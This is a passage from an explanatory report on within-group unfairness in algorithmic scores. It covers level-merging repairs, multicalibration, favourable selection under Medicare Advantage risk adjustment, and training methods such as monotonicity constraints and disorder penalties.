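| 1 and 2 merged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
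| 2 and 3 merged | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| All merged | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The pooling algorithm starts by merging levels 1 and 2, because the share in group 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The share in group 2 is then 0.4 in the merged level and only 0.2 in level 3, so the algorithm merges everything into a single level. But merging only levels 2 and 3 would have been enough. The share would then rise from 0.4 to 0.5 in group 1 and from 0.2 to 0.4 in group 2, and the score would keep two levels. The algorithm failed because it fixed the drop in group 1 by merging level 2 with level 1 instead of level 3.

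Okati and colleagues find the best merge with dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. The method considers every block of neighbouring levels that could come last, and looks up the best arrangement of the levels below it. In the example, there are three possible last blocks:

- Level 3 alone doesn't work. Group 2 has a share of 0.2 there, which is lower than in level 2 (0.6) or in levels 1 and 2 merged (0.4).
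- Levels 2 and 3 work with level 1 below them, which gives two levels.
- All three together give one level.

The second option is best. For longer scores, the method only has to compare each block with the one just below it, because the order among the lower blocks has already been checked. The work grows with the cube of the number of levels, so 40 levels and four groups take on the order of 256,000 steps.

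### What the repair costs

In the census test, Okati and colleagues drew up shortlists expected to contain five qualified people from a pool of 100. The lists were about 6 to 7.5 people long, and they were only slightly longer with the repaired score than with the original. The repair had a larger effect on the score's detail. Even when the original score had 40 levels, the best merge kept at most about 16 for groups defined by citizenship or race.

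Okati and colleagues argue that longer shortlists shift the burden of a poor score from the applicants to the employer, who has to interview more people. They say the employer should reconsider using the model at all if very few score levels are left.

The repair also harms some applicants in a way that the length of the shortlist doesn't show. Suppose each level in the three-level example contains 50 people from each group, and the employer has 100 places. With the original score, the employer takes everyone in level 3. This is right for group 1, where people with a 0.8 chance of being qualified are chosen over those with a 0.2 chance, but wrong for group 2, where people with a 0.2 chance are chosen over those with a 0.6 chance. After the repair, the employer has to draw 100 people at random from levels 2 and 3. Members of group 1 with a 0.8 chance of being qualified now have only a 50%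 chance of a place, the same as those with a 0.2 chance, and the expected number of qualified people chosen falls from 50 to 45.

This is still cherry-picking under Favier and Calders's definition because the draw is random. The repair guarantees only that, within a group, people in a higher level are on average at least as likely to be qualified as people in a lower level. It does not distinguish between people in the same level.

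An employer could reduce these drawbacks by tolerating small reversals. Okati and colleagues suggest setting a maximum reversal for each group and changing one line of the algorithm to allow reversals up to that size. But the algorithm compares only neighbouring blocks, so small reversals can add up. If the shares in a group are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 at three successive levels, each drop is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the first share exceeds the third by 0.10.

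### Calibration inside every group

Within-group calibration is stricter, because it requires a score to match observed frequencies in each group separately. About 70% of the women given 0.7 must be qualified, and about 70% of the men given 0.7 must be too. This implies the right order within each group, because a higher score then means a higher chance of being qualified.

Merging levels often can't make a score accurate within each group. Suppose a score has two equally large levels, each split evenly between two groups. The share of qualified people rises from 0.3 at the lower level to 0.5 at the upper level in one group, and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the other. Both groups are ordered correctly, but at each level the score is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Merging the levels gives shares of 0.4 and 0.6, so a single score still can't match both groups. Okati and colleagues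 proved that no merge of neighbouring levels can make the score accurate within both groups if one group has a lower share of qualified people at every level and the groups' relative sizes are the same throughout.

In most of the census experiments, no merge achieved calibration inside every group. The researchers then allowed the smallest error that made a solution possible, but the resulting merges kept fewer levels than their own repair and sometimes still misordered the members of a group.

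Within-group calibration is much easier to achieve if the employer is allowed to use group membership. It could score each of the 200 job applicants at the rate for their own group and level, which would be 0.8 and 0.7 in A and 0.3 and 0.2 in B. Everyone would then be in the right order, but if the employer took the top 100, it would choose all of group A and nobody from group B. It would have to reserve places or use separate cut-offs to keep anyone from B on the list.

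#### Multicalibration

A score that is calibrated within a group can still disadvantage the group's best members. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) described a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community, but the lender still turns away people who would have been good borrowers.

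Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups, such as all those defined by a combination of four attributes. If such a combination in the lender's data identifies the community's good borrowers, their scores have to be accurate too. The algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score, corrects those people's scores, and repeats. Unlike merging, this can separate people who had the same score and move some of them past others. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the algorithm can correct any model without making its predictions less accurate overall.

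Approximate calibration guarantees only an approximate order. If a group's scores can be off by 0.05, members who score 0.50 may have a 0.55 chance of the outcome, while those who score 0.55 have a 0.50 chance. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the error takes about four times as much data for a small, fixed set of groups, but about eight times as much if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. Even a fixed set can require a lot of data, because ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership.

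More complex collections of groups require still more data, as Okoroafor (2026) shows in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. For some collections, training a multicalibrated model takes less computation than measuring how far an existing model is from being multicalibrated.

Experiments have given mixed results on how much these corrections help. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of such algorithms. On tables of personal data, the calibration error of the worst-off group was no lower with these algorithms than with ordinary training of simple neural networks. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings and worked best with large amounts of data.

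A newer method did much better on the census employment data. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which Okati co-wrote, started from a logistic regression and repeatedly trained decision trees to correct it, giving them the previous round's scores as an extra feature. This reduced the multicalibration error by 93% on the employment data and by 56% on average over 11 datasets. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the error by only 1.4% on average and increased it on four datasets. Meta, which developed the new method, uses it in hundreds of models.

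The two studies started from different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. A logistic regression adds up the effects of separate features, so it can easily miss a feature that matters differently in different groups, while a neural network can learn such differences by itself. The risks that Okati and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from using a simple model, and a better one might misorder fewer people without any merging. Neither study tested this directly, because both measured calibration error rather than the order of people within groups.

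### Which groups, and how small?

Merging protects only the groups that the employer names. A score can rank women correctly as a whole and still misorder immigrant women. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) raises the possibility that a conclusion reverses again each time an analyst accounts for another factor.

Okati and colleagues leave open how to guarantee the right order in every group that a model could identify from the data. Adding more groups to their method would make random error worse. The method requires the employer to know the exact share of qualified people in each group at each level, though they say it can be adapted if the errors have a known limit. In a group with only a dozen people at each level, that limit would be very wide. An employer that treats every apparent reversal as real will merge levels that were in the right order, but ignoring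 reversals that could be due to chance means missing some real ones in the smallest groups.

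## How do payment formulas and performance targets reward picking favourable cases?

An employer whose score is wrong within a group ranks people in the wrong order by accident. But if a government pays insurers using a formula with the same kind of error, the insurers can profit by attracting people who will cost less than the formula predicts. This is called favourable selection, and an insurer that maximises its income under the formula will do it.

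Suppose a government sorts people into classes by the few facts it records about them, and pays an insurer *r* for each person in a class. The insurer knows more, and expects a particular person to cost *c*. If it also spends *s* on attracting that person, its expected gain is

*r − c − s*

If the payment *r* equals the average cost in the class, an insurer that accepts everyone in the class breaks even. An insurer that attracts only people for whom *c* + *s* is below *r* makes a profit, and the government overpays by *r* − *c* for each of them, even though its formula pays the correct average for the class as a whole.

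### Two cancer patients with the same payment

In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) give an example with two cancer patients. One is in remission and will cost 6, while the other is having chemotherapy and will cost 13. The payment formula includes only their cancer diagnosis, so the insurer receives the average, 9.5, for either. Attracting either patient costs 2. The insurer therefore gains 1.5 on the patient in remission and loses 5.5 on the one having chemotherapy.

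The example also has a healthy person, who will cost 5, and compares this formula with a cruder one that pays 8 for everybody.

| | Healthy | Cancer, in remission | Cancer, in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Insurer's gain if everyone brings 8 | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Insurer's gain if payment depends on illness (5, 9.5, 9.5) | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

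Under the crude formula, the insurer pursues healthy people and the government overpays by 3 for each. Under the more accurate formula, it pursues patients in remission and the government overpays by 3.5. The overpayment rises because costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. If the two cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment is 2.5, less than under the crude formula, so a more accurate formula can raise or lower the overpayment.

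Actual medical costs vary more among people with higher predicted costs. Brown and colleagues calculated that an insurer could be overpaid by at most $3,500 for someone whose predicted cost is half the average. If the insurer avoided the most expensive tenth of people whose predicted cost is five times the average, it would be overpaid by an average of more than $9,000 per person for the rest.

A government can weaken the incentive by paying more for everyone. If it raises all payments in the example by 20%, the insurer gains 3.4 from attracting only the patient in remission, but 4.8 from enrolling all three people. But the government then pays 28.8 for care that costs 24.

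An insurer that selects like this takes the cases that are best for its own finances, whereas a bank required to meet equal precision across groups may take a group's weakest applicants. In both situations, a single figure represents everyone in a class, and the decision maker gains from differences within the class that the figure doesn't reflect.

### What happened when Medicare began to pay for illness

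Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. People can instead join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed sum for each member. A plan has to accept every applicant in its area, so it can't turn away a chemotherapy patient. But it can influence who applies through its advertising, its choice of doctors and hospitals, and extras such as gym membership.

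Before 2004, the payment depended almost entirely on facts such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in costs. The government then phased in a formula based on about 70 disease categories, which explained 11%. Earlier research suggested that insurers could predict at least 20% to 25% of it. The formula gives each person a "risk score", their predicted cost relative to the average, so someone with a score of 2 is predicted to cost twice as much as the average member.

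Brown and colleagues used survey and claims data from 1994 to 2006, which included about 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. They compared each person's costs in the year before moving with the costs of people who stayed.

Before the change, people who moved had cost $2,847 less than people who stayed, and the gap was no smaller afterwards. The risk scores of people who moved rose, closing about a third of the gap in scores between the two groups, so plans were taking on more people with recorded illnesses. But the costs of people who moved fell by about $1,200 relative to people who stayed and had the same risk score. Before 2004, people in the two groups with the same score had cost almost the same, which suggests that the new formula would have worked if the same kinds of people had kept joining.

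The $1,200 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $600. When Brown and colleagues used the government's own risk scores for 2004 to 2006 instead of reconstructing them, they got a larger and more precise estimate of about $1,660. They also note that evidence from after 2006 is mixed, perhaps because the government had by then raised payments across the board.

Selection within a class can be seen directly in the formula's category for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. A year of treatment for breast cancer cost about $1,900 less than for prostate cancer, so a single payment tended to be too high for women. After the formula began to affect payments in 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, and men did not. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split the ten largest disease categories by sex. The more the formula overpaid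 for a group, the more likely its members were to join. They found no such pattern before 2004, when these errors didn't affect payments.

The error can also reinforce itself, because the government updates its formula using the costs of people who are still in traditional Medicare. If the cheaper patients with a disease leave, the average cost of those who remain goes up, and so does the payment for that disease.

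### How large is the effect now?

In its latest report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates that the government will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026. That is $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection adds $57 billion, and coding intensity adds $22 billion because private plans tend to record more diagnoses, which raises their members' risk scores. Without these two effects, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

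No one can observe what a plan's members would have cost in traditional Medicare, so MedPAC starts with people who switched from traditional Medicare to a plan. In the simplest version of its method, it compares their spending in the year before the switch with the spending of people who stayed, adjusting for county and risk score. After these adjustments, people who joined a plan in 2023 had spent 87% as much as those who stayed.

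This ratio overstates the long-run gap if people tend to switch after an unusually cheap year. MedPAC's fuller method therefore estimates how the gap changes over time, using similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare. It then extends the results to all other members, matching them to switchers who joined in the same year, had the same eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) and were alike in whether they died in the next two years. For 2023, it found that members would have cost 91% of what the formula predicted. Payments were therefore too high by

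*1/0.91 − 1 ≈ 10%*

The 2026 figure, about 11%, is a projection from these data.

MedPAC also checked the estimates against the plans' bids, which state what the plans expect care to cost. Without any allowance for selection and coding, the 2026 bids imply that plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would for the same people. With MedPAC's allowances, the saving is 18%. Three recent studies found savings of 12% to 16%, which makes 28% hard to believe. The comparison supports the estimated combined size of selection and coding, though not the split between them, and MedPAC acknowledges that the three studies have limitations.

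The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar total by reviewing the research literature. It estimated that federal spending on a person rises by roughly 15% if they move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). That figure includes coding as well as selection.

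### The insurers' objections

Insurers still dispute the estimate. MedPAC's chair defended it at an industry event in September 2026 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

One complaint is that switchers are a minority of members. In 2023, MedPAC could use the records of only 26% of members (excluding those with kidney failure), and 35% had never been in traditional Medicare. The Better Medicare Alliance (2025), an industry group, says 62% of members are left out. AHIP's *New Analysis Rebuts MedPAC’s Claims about Medicare Advantage* (2025), a statement from the insurers' trade association, cites an analysis by the data company Inovalon of people who join a private plan as soon as they qualify for Medicare. In that analysis, their risk scores before joining were about 11% higher than those of people who chose traditional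 Medicare.

But a higher risk score also brings a higher payment. Selection is favourable if people cost less than their scores predict, and in the study by Brown and colleagues, favourable selection increased while the scores of new members rose. MedPAC cites two recent studies of people who join directly, and both found more favourable selection than MedPAC finds among switchers. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) notes that another Inovalon study also found more. The Schaeffer paper's two authors are not neutral either, since one is a former vice chair of MedPAC and both have published their own estimates of favourable selection.

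A second objection is harder to answer. FTI Consulting's *Reviewing Methodological Issues in MedPAC Analysis* (2025), which insurers' groups supported, suggests that people who plan to leave traditional Medicare may put off treatment until they are in a plan with lower out-of-pocket costs. Their spending would then be low in their last year of traditional Medicare and high soon afterwards. MedPAC's correction for years of unusually low spending relies on people who stayed in traditional Medicare, who had no such reason to wait. The correction could therefore miss part of the rebound and make the estimate of selection too high. Neither side gives a figure for how much care people postpone.

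FTI Consulting also objected that MedPAC left out people with kidney failure and ignored the plans' bids. The 2026 estimate includes these people, and MedPAC found essentially no selection among them in either direction. It also uses the amounts plans receive, which reflect their bids.

MedPAC compares people who later switch to private plans with people who stay in traditional Medicare, while both groups are still in traditional Medicare. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues that the apparent selection is an illusion created by doctors in traditional Medicare recording too few diagnoses. But missing diagnoses would create a false gap only if they were more common in one group than in the other. Paragon also says private plans may spend less because they manage care better, but this doesn't explain a gap that exists before people join.

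### How much of this do algorithms do?

MedPAC's $57 billion figure counts any gap between members' predicted costs and what they would have cost in traditional Medicare, whatever the reason, so it doesn't measure deliberate selection. Some people rarely go to the doctor even when they are ill, and they may accept a limited choice of doctors in return for lower premiums. Plans may also design benefits that appeal less to people who cost more than their risk scores predict. MedPAC says the available data often can't separate these causes.

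Brown and colleagues found several possible explanations for how private plans ended up with favourable cases, but none was definitive. Compared with people in traditional Medicare, members of private plans were more likely to be dissatisfied with their care and to leave if they were in poor health. Plans may have treated healthy members better, or sick people may have disliked the plans' restrictions. Earlier studies had found that plans aimed their advertising at healthy people.

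Insurers' records of their members' treatment, which the government lacked, also gave them the information to select more precisely. Hispanic people with a history of heart failure, for example, cost about $3,500 less than the formula paid for them. An insurer could find such a group in its data and advertise to it, and a predictive model would make the search easier. But neither Brown and colleagues nor MedPAC observed an insurer using a model in this way. The evidence for algorithmic selection within a risk class is therefore thin, and these studies can't show whether lenders do something similar among borrowers with the same credit rating.

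### Judging a training programme by its placement rate

Performance targets create the same incentive without insurance. Suppose a funder judges a job-training provider by the share of its trainees who find work. The provider has 100 places and two kinds of applicant, with these invented chances of finding work:

| Applicant | Without training | With training | Extra jobs per 100 trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
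| Recently employed | 80% | 85% | 5 |
| Long out of work | 20% | 50% | 30 |

If the provider fills its places with people who were recently employed, 85 of them find work, but only 5 because of the training. If it takes people who have been out of work for a long time, 50 find work, 30 of them because of the training. A provider that wants a high placement rate will choose the first group.

The funder could try to correct for this by comparing each provider's results with those expected from its trainees' education. If the two kinds of applicant are equally common and have the same education, the expected rate without training is 50% for both. A provider that takes the recently employed beats this rate by 35 percentage points, while one that takes the long-term unemployed matches it. The correction fails because it leaves out recent work history, which the provider can see on an application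 form.

Taking recently employed people first is the right order if the aim is for trainees to have jobs afterwards, but it is cherry-picking if the aim is to help people get jobs they would not otherwise have got, because that aim calls for the opposite order.

A provider can also get a good result without selecting patients. Shaw (2026), in *What Actuarial Modeling Reveals About Value-Based Care in Oncology*, reports on a discussion among statisticians about payment schemes that reward cancer practices for the value of their care. These schemes often lack data on tumour markers such as HER2, which helps doctors choose drugs for breast cancer patients. A practice can then look better or worse than others just because of the patients who happen to come to it. More data can make the result look more precise without removing this bias. A funder therefore can't tell from a good result alone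 whether a practice gave better care, chose its patients or was lucky.

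## Can a change of training method remove it?

Whether a new training method can remove within-group unfairness depends on the cause. The training objective may reward ranking people in the wrong order, the model may lack the information to rank them correctly, or its estimates may be poor. A learning algorithm that gets closer to the best possible value of its objective improves poor estimates and can sometimes make up for missing information. But if the objective rewards the wrong order, such an algorithm is likely to make the problem worse.

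### What a better learner changes

In the earlier university example, the best plan for meeting the precision target rejected some of the stronger women while admitting weaker ones. A crude algorithm might miss that plan and produce an ordinary threshold instead, while a better algorithm would come closer to the cherry-picking plan.

No experiment shows this directly. It is a deduction from theorems by Baumann and colleagues and by Favier and Calders, which describe the best rule for someone who knows everyone's true chances. More data and a more flexible model bring a developer closer to that knowledge. The deduction assumes that training maximises the stated objective, but developers often substitute a smoother function that is easier to optimise. It also doesn't apply to demographic parity or equal opportunity, which always allow an optimal rule without cherry-picking.

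Missing information is a different problem. The employer who scored 200 applicants only on whether they had taken a course ranked applicants in the wrong order within both groups. A better algorithm would have given the same scores, because they were already calibrated. The employer needed to know each applicant's group. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example: a university should give less weight to admission test scores in a wealthy population that pays for tutors. A model without data on wealth has to use one weight for everyone, and a better algorithm helps only if other features reveal who is wealthy.

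Poor estimates are the easiest cause to deal with, as improvements in language models that screen job applications show. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job adverts to write résumés that met each job's requirements. They made weaker versions by removing some required qualifications and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. The two résumés in each pair otherwise described the same candidate, so a model that chose the weaker one made an error that had nothing to do with the candidate's group.

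Larger and newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, but several models often fell short of 95%, and models made more mistakes when the résumés were more alike. Declining to choose counted as a mistake. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. The pairs were also easy, because one candidate had everything the other had and more. The test doesn't measure how often a model ranks candidates with different strengths in the wrong order.

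### Training the score first and setting cut-offs afterwards

Favier and Calders advise developers to stop treating fairness as something to optimise. They recommend first training a well-calibrated score with no fairness term, then applying a fairness policy to the decisions as a separate step. The policy could, for example, set a separate cut-off for each group to correct a bias in the data or carry out affirmative action.

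This approach needs a score that ranks people correctly within each group, which overall calibration doesn't ensure, and a decision maker who knows each person's group. The decision maker can then set a separate cut-off for each group and never pass over a stronger member of a group for a weaker one. Lipton and colleagues proved that no group-blind rule selecting the same share of each group can be more accurate than this. Separate cut-offs are still the best rule if the employer also promises that nobody in the disadvantaged group will lose a place they would have had without the policy.

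People whose chances lie between the old cut-off and the new one end up worse off. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 American patients from their age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggests that a patient typically benefits from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A single cut-off at that level screens 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, a hospital would need a cut-off of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Asian patients with a risk of 2% would then miss a test that they could expect to benefit from, and White patients with a risk of 1.2% would get one whose drawbacks outweigh its expected benefit to them. This would happen even though the patients in each group are ranked in the right order.

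A bank that separates the two steps can still end up with an upper-bound threshold under equal precision. But it would have to write down a rule such as "reject everyone in this group who scores above 0.84", which is much easier to notice than the same behaviour inside a trained model.

Favier and Calders warn that cut-offs can hide cherry-picking if the developer has already trained the score for fairness. Suppose Clara has a 0.8 chance of repaying a loan and Dana a 0.5 chance, but a score trained with a fairness term gives Clara 0.55 and Dana 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.6 for women, the bank lends to Dana and rejects Clara. An auditor who compares the decisions with the scores will see nothing wrong, because Dana has the higher score. To find the fault, the auditor needs records of who repaid, or a second score trained without the fairness term.

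### Monotonicity constraints

A developer can also rule out certain mistakes in advance. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, proposed forcing a model never to lower a person's score because a qualification improves. If *z* is the qualification, *x* stands for all the other features and *f* is the score, the constraint is

*f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z)* for every *x*, every *z* and every δ > 0

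They showed why this might be necessary by training a neural network on data from 19,064 law students. The network used university grades and an admission test score to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam. Among students with a test score of 15, it rated someone with a grade average of 2.7 higher than someone with 3.5. The training data contained few students with some combinations of grades and test scores, so the network may have learned from noise. Gradient boosted trees, another common method, made the same kind of mistake.

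To impose the constraint, Wang and Gupta used a model that adds up one curve per feature:

*f = c₁(grades) + c₂(test score)*

Each curve consists of straight segments, and the training algorithm allows only curves that never fall. The constrained model made correct predictions for 94.97% of students in the test data, compared with 94.89% without the constraint.

Wang and Gupta found a similar fault using data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. An unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people who were five or six months behind on a bill than for people who were two or three months behind, because only 122 people in the training data were at least three months behind. The constraint removed the fault. It made almost no difference to accuracy in a model with two features, but accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.9% in a model with 24 features. They attributed this drop to chance,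 since accuracy on the training data barely changed.

The constraint holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data. If the developer constrains every feature, the model can't rank an applicant below someone who is worse on all of them. But the constraint doesn't restrict how the model ranks two applicants with different strengths. With two unrelated features, one applicant is ahead on both in half of all pairs, but with ten unrelated features, one is ahead on all ten in only about one pair in 500. Real qualifications tend to go together, which makes such pairs more common, but many comparisons still involve a trade-off.

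The constraint also cannot supply missing information. The score based on the training course already satisfies it, because taking the course never lowers anyone's score, yet that score ranks people in the wrong order within both groups. The constraint can even impose a wrong order. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. If its students are good, people with a 2.7 may be more likely to pass the bar than people with a 3.5, and a model without data on where they studied would be wrong to rank them lower.

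### A penalty for changing the order

Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, keep the fairness term in training and add a second term to protect the order within groups. They first train a model without any fairness rule and treat its ranking as the correct one. They then train a second model to minimise

*prediction error + λ × (gap between groups) + η × (disorder within groups)*

The developer chooses λ and η, which set how much weight each term gets.

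For yes-or-no decisions, let *a₁₀* be the share of a group that the first model accepts and the second rejects, and *a₀₁* the share that moves the other way. The disorder in a group is the smaller of the two, so it is zero if every change in the group goes in the same direction. For demographic parity, Kim and colleagues prefer a version that counts only the changes in the wrong direction:

*max(a₁₀ in the disadvantaged group, a₀₁ in the advantaged group)*

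They tested this version on the Adult data using a neural network that predicts high incomes. The test set contains 5,421 women and 10,860 men.

| | No fairness term | Gap term only | Gap and disorder terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 479 | 816 | 685 |
| Men selected | 2,808 | 1,949 | 1,658 |
| Women who lost their place | – | 13 | 18 |
| Men who gained a place | – | 86 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 83.7% | 83.9% |

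With the disorder term, the number of people who moved in the wrong direction fell from 99 to 46, and accuracy was slightly higher. But the model also selected 131 fewer women, and it reached a similar gap between the groups mainly by rejecting more men. The figures for accuracy, gap and disorder don't show these extra rejections. On COMPAS, the term reduced disorder only from 14.2% to 12.0%.

The yes-or-no version also misses some clear cases of cherry-picking. It would not penalize the university that met its precision target by admitting 20 women who were certain to drop out, because this moves 20 women from rejection to admission and none from admission to rejection.

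Kim and colleagues have another version for scores, which would detect this because it compares every pair of people in a group. The next table shows the share of pairs that a neural network kept in their original order when the aim was to equalise average scores, averaged over the two groups. A random order would keep about 50% of pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs in original order, gap term only | With disorder term | AUC, no fairness term | AUC, gap term only | AUC, with disorder term |
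|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 89.1% | 0.908 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| Bank marketing | 67.1% | 76.1% | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Law students | 64.0% | 73.8% | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| COMPAS | 56.1% | 62.3% | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.766 |

The term reduced the disorder on every dataset, but a lot remained. On COMPAS, well over a third of pairs were still in a different order. The AUC rose a little each time, partly because the term pulls the scores back towards those of the first model, which was trained only to predict well.

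The method isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of people on the wrong side of the cut-off, because an algorithm can't easily minimise a count. Kim and colleagues replace the count with a smooth penalty function that adds 1 + *m* for someone whose score is a distance *m* on the wrong side. One person who is 9 units over therefore adds 10, while five people who are each 0.1 over add only 5.5 together. Training can lower the penalty by moving the one person to the right side and the five to the wrong side, which puts more people in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues saw something like this under equal opportunity, where some models had a lower penalty but more disorder than models trained without the penalty. In one test on the bank data, the disorder was 12.2% with or without it.

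Counting pairs also gives a swap between two nearly equal applicants the same weight as a swap between the best and worst applicants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a ranking error that gives more weight to larger mistakes, but calculating it requires knowing people's true skill, and it combines pairs within a group with pairs across groups.

### Learning without favouring a weaker candidate

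A lender with no records has to learn from the loans it makes, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Ordinary learning algorithms sometimes choose a less promising applicant over a better one to gain information. Joseph and colleagues studied the effects of forbidding this. Their rule requires that, with high probability, the lender never gives one applicant a higher chance of selection than another at any point in the learning process unless the first really is better.

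In the simplest version, the lender sorts applicants into *k* types with unknown repayment rates. For each type, it keeps a range that very probably contains the true rate and that narrows as the lender makes more loans. It must treat two types equally as long as their ranges overlap. Suppose the ranges are 30–50%, 45–70% and 65–90%. The lender can be confident that the third type is better than the first. But the first and second types might be equally good, as might the second and third, so it has to choose among all three at random. If a fourth type has a range of 5–20%, the lender can stop lending to it for good.

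This caution slows the lender's learning. Without the rule, a lender can start to do well after a number of loans roughly proportional to *k*. With the rule, it needs a number proportional to *k³*, so going from ten types to twenty doubles the first number but multiplies the second by eight. Joseph and colleagues proved that any algorithm that obeys the rule must learn this slowly in some cases. In their hardest case, neighbouring types differ by only about 1/*k*, and the lender needs about *k²* loans to each type to detect the difference. Until then it has to spread its loans evenly over all *k* types, which takes about *k³* loans in total.

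When the lender also uses individual features, the number of loans it needs to learn from depends on how those features relate to repayment. If the chance of repaying is a weighted sum of the features, learning is slower but still practical. If people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no earlier default, the number of loans needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even though the same problem is easy without the rule.

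The rule allows a lottery between strong and weak applicants while the lender is uncertain. This counts as cherry-picking under Favier and Calders' definition, but a stronger applicant never has a smaller chance than a weaker one.

In the original model, the lender sees one applicant from each group at a time, so it compares people only across groups. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to pools with any number of applicants from the same group. Both versions forbid favouring a weaker member of one group over a stronger member of another, which rules out a lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group. A lender that wanted such a cut-off would have to apply the rule only within groups.

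### When the recorded outcomes are biased within a group

Recorded outcomes can be unfair to some members of a group. Using a separate cut-off for each group does not change the resulting ranking within a group, as in the earlier example of the two men's CVs.

Kim and colleagues' penalty would make this harder to correct, because it discourages any departure from the biased order. They assume that historical bias affects whole groups rather than individuals within them, and acknowledge that this assumption needs more debate. The cautious lender's algorithm has the same weakness. If an employer used it with managers' biased ratings of staff, it would assign higher confidence to the wrong order as more ratings came in.

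Monotonicity constraints can help because they add a judgement that doesn't come from the data. Wang and Gupta give an invented example in which a model predicts how highly recruiters will rate a résumé. Past recruiters discriminated by age, so the model lowers the scores of candidates with long experience unless it is constrained not to. The constrained model may seem less accurate when the developer tests it on equally biased ratings, so test accuracy is a poor guide to whether the constraint was right.

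The developer still has to know which feature the bias worked through, and higher values of that feature must be clearly better or clearly worse. Wang and Gupta note that their method doesn't directly apply to addresses, photographs or voice recordings.

### When the decision maker can't use group membership

If law or policy forbids using race or sex in decisions, separate cut-offs aren't allowed. In the diabetes study, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also trained a model without race and ethnicity. With that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one that wasn't worthwhile. These are errors in the estimated level of risk. A race-blind score might still rank Asian patients correctly among themselves, but the hospital couldn't give them the lower cut-off that would correct the error.

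A decision maker that still wants to narrow a gap between groups has to favour features that are more common in the disadvantaged group, such as long hair in the earlier hiring example. In graduate admissions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), this favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants, including women, in fields such as machine learning. Lipton and colleagues add that developers gain from collecting more features that predict group membership, even ones unrelated to the outcome.

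The penalty for disorder can be used under such a ban, because Kim and colleagues' method needs group membership only during training. But it can't always narrow the gap between groups while preserving the order within them. Suppose every combination of features occurs among both men and women. A group-blind model gives a man the same score as a woman with the same features, so if it keeps the original order among women, it keeps the original order for everyone. The employer can then only raise or lower one common cut-off. If that doesn't close the gap, the employer has to accept some disorder within groups. This limit follows from the definitions and may explain part of the disorder that remained in the tests.

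The cautious lender has a related difficulty. The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues learns a separate formula for each group. If the lender had to use one formula for everyone and the groups differed, its ranges could exclude the true chances, and the guarantee would then fail.

Monotonicity constraints don't require group membership at any stage. But a constraint on experience wouldn't have protected the short-haired women who lost their jobs because of the hair-length rule, since a score can rise with experience and still give extra credit for long hair. To protect them, the employer would have to remove hair length from the model, and the model would then lose the feature that had narrowed the gap.

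## Why is it hard to see in an opaque model, and does the law require anyone to look?

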